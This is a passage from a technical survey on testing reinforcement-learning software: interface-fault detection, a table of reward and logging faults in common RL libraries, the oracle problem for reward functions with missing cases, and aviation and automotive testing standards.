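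At each step, Gou and Lu recorded what the environment received and returned and what the trainer sent and received, then compared the two records. This detected the fault in all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where they used it, identified the step and the value, and raised no false alarms. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to the training time. They define a fault at the interface as a difference between the two records, so perfect detection is unsurprising, but the result shows that the method is practical.

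They also list faults of this kind in widely used software:

| Software | Fault |
|---|---|
| Gymnasium 1.3 | in one reset mode, the log left out the first reward of every episode after an environment's first |
| RLlib | an agent without a last observation got a reward of 0 instead of the environment's reward |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | the software dropped rewards earned while the opponent moved |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | the software converted some continuous actions to whole numbers |

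In a test of the Gymnasium fault, episodes with a total reward of 15 over 5 steps appeared in the log with a total reward of 14 over 4 steps. Version 1.4 fixed the fault. The RLlib fault is a default like those in section 2.

The 723 normal-looking policies could also suggest that small faults are often harmless. Gou and Lu say that most of the faults changed the record of the experiment rather than the quality of the policy. But they used only one training method and tasks with frequent rewards, and they warn that the policies may not hold up as well in harder tasks. A missing case in a reward function, such as the one *µPRL* found in a real project, could do more damage because it occurs at the same speed every time and the policy can learn to exploit it during training.

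The step-by-step comparison would not detect a missing case in the reward function. If the reward at 30 falls through to 0, the environment sends 0 and the trainer receives 0, so the two records match.

### When no expected result exists

A tester needs an expected result to decide whether a test has passed. Software engineers call the source of that result an oracle. The designer's original two rules don't give an expected result for v = 30, so a test can show that the reward changes from +1 to 0 and then to −1, but not that 0 is wrong. The solver-based check from section 7 has the same limit, since it finds the input the rules don't cover but can't determine what the reward there should be.

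The most direct solution is to ask a person. When Dobslaw and colleagues found unexpected behaviour in one of Julia's standard functions, they reported it and later contributed a correction to the documentation. A surprising test result may therefore mean that the description needs to change, not the program. The person's decision should go into the specification so that the next tester doesn't face the same question. People can judge only a limited number of cases, so it is better to show them a few different boundaries than hundreds of similar ones.

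A program can make a first selection by comparing each case with its neighbours, as in section 2, and flagging results that match neither side, such as a reward of 0 at 30. This can raise false alarms, because some designers want a special value at a single point, such as a bonus for stopping exactly at a target. It also misses defaults that nobody chose but that match a neighbouring result. For example, if the code ends in an `else` that gives −1, the reward at 30 matches the reward at 31 and isn't flagged.

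A second specification can sometimes supply the answer. For DeepJanus, the road design guidelines made it possible to tell which failures occurred on realistic roads. For the brake, a requirement to stop at least 5 metres from any obstacle would settle whether a command of 0.5 at 40 metres is acceptable, even though the rules about braking commands don't mention that distance. But the second specification has to be developed independently of the first. On flight 72, two separately programmed channels accepted the same spike because both followed the same requirements.

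### Testing standards

Under DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, developers should test numerical inputs with boundary values and valid equivalence classes, according to the US Navy report *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020). An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat in the same way. Developers should also test with invalid values. The fault on flight 72 shows the limits of such tests, because it depended on the timing of two spikes and not just on the size of one.

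Riccio and Tonella cite ISO/PAS 21448, a document on the safety of assisted and autonomous driving. Under it, developers should identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. This approach can also be applied to a car with a learned policy, because it concerns driving situations rather than code. Riccio and Tonella point out that engineers can't easily identify these situations by hand, because a network's behaviour doesn't break down into logical conditions. They developed DeepJanus partly to help identify them.

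The aviation tests are harder to apply to learned policies. A tester can run a policy at both ends of its distance and speed ranges, but testing the ends of each range makes little sense for a camera image with a million pixels. Equivalence classes are hard to define even for simple inputs, because the network has no branches to derive them from. They have to come from the written specification, so an input that the specification leaves out doesn't belong to any class.
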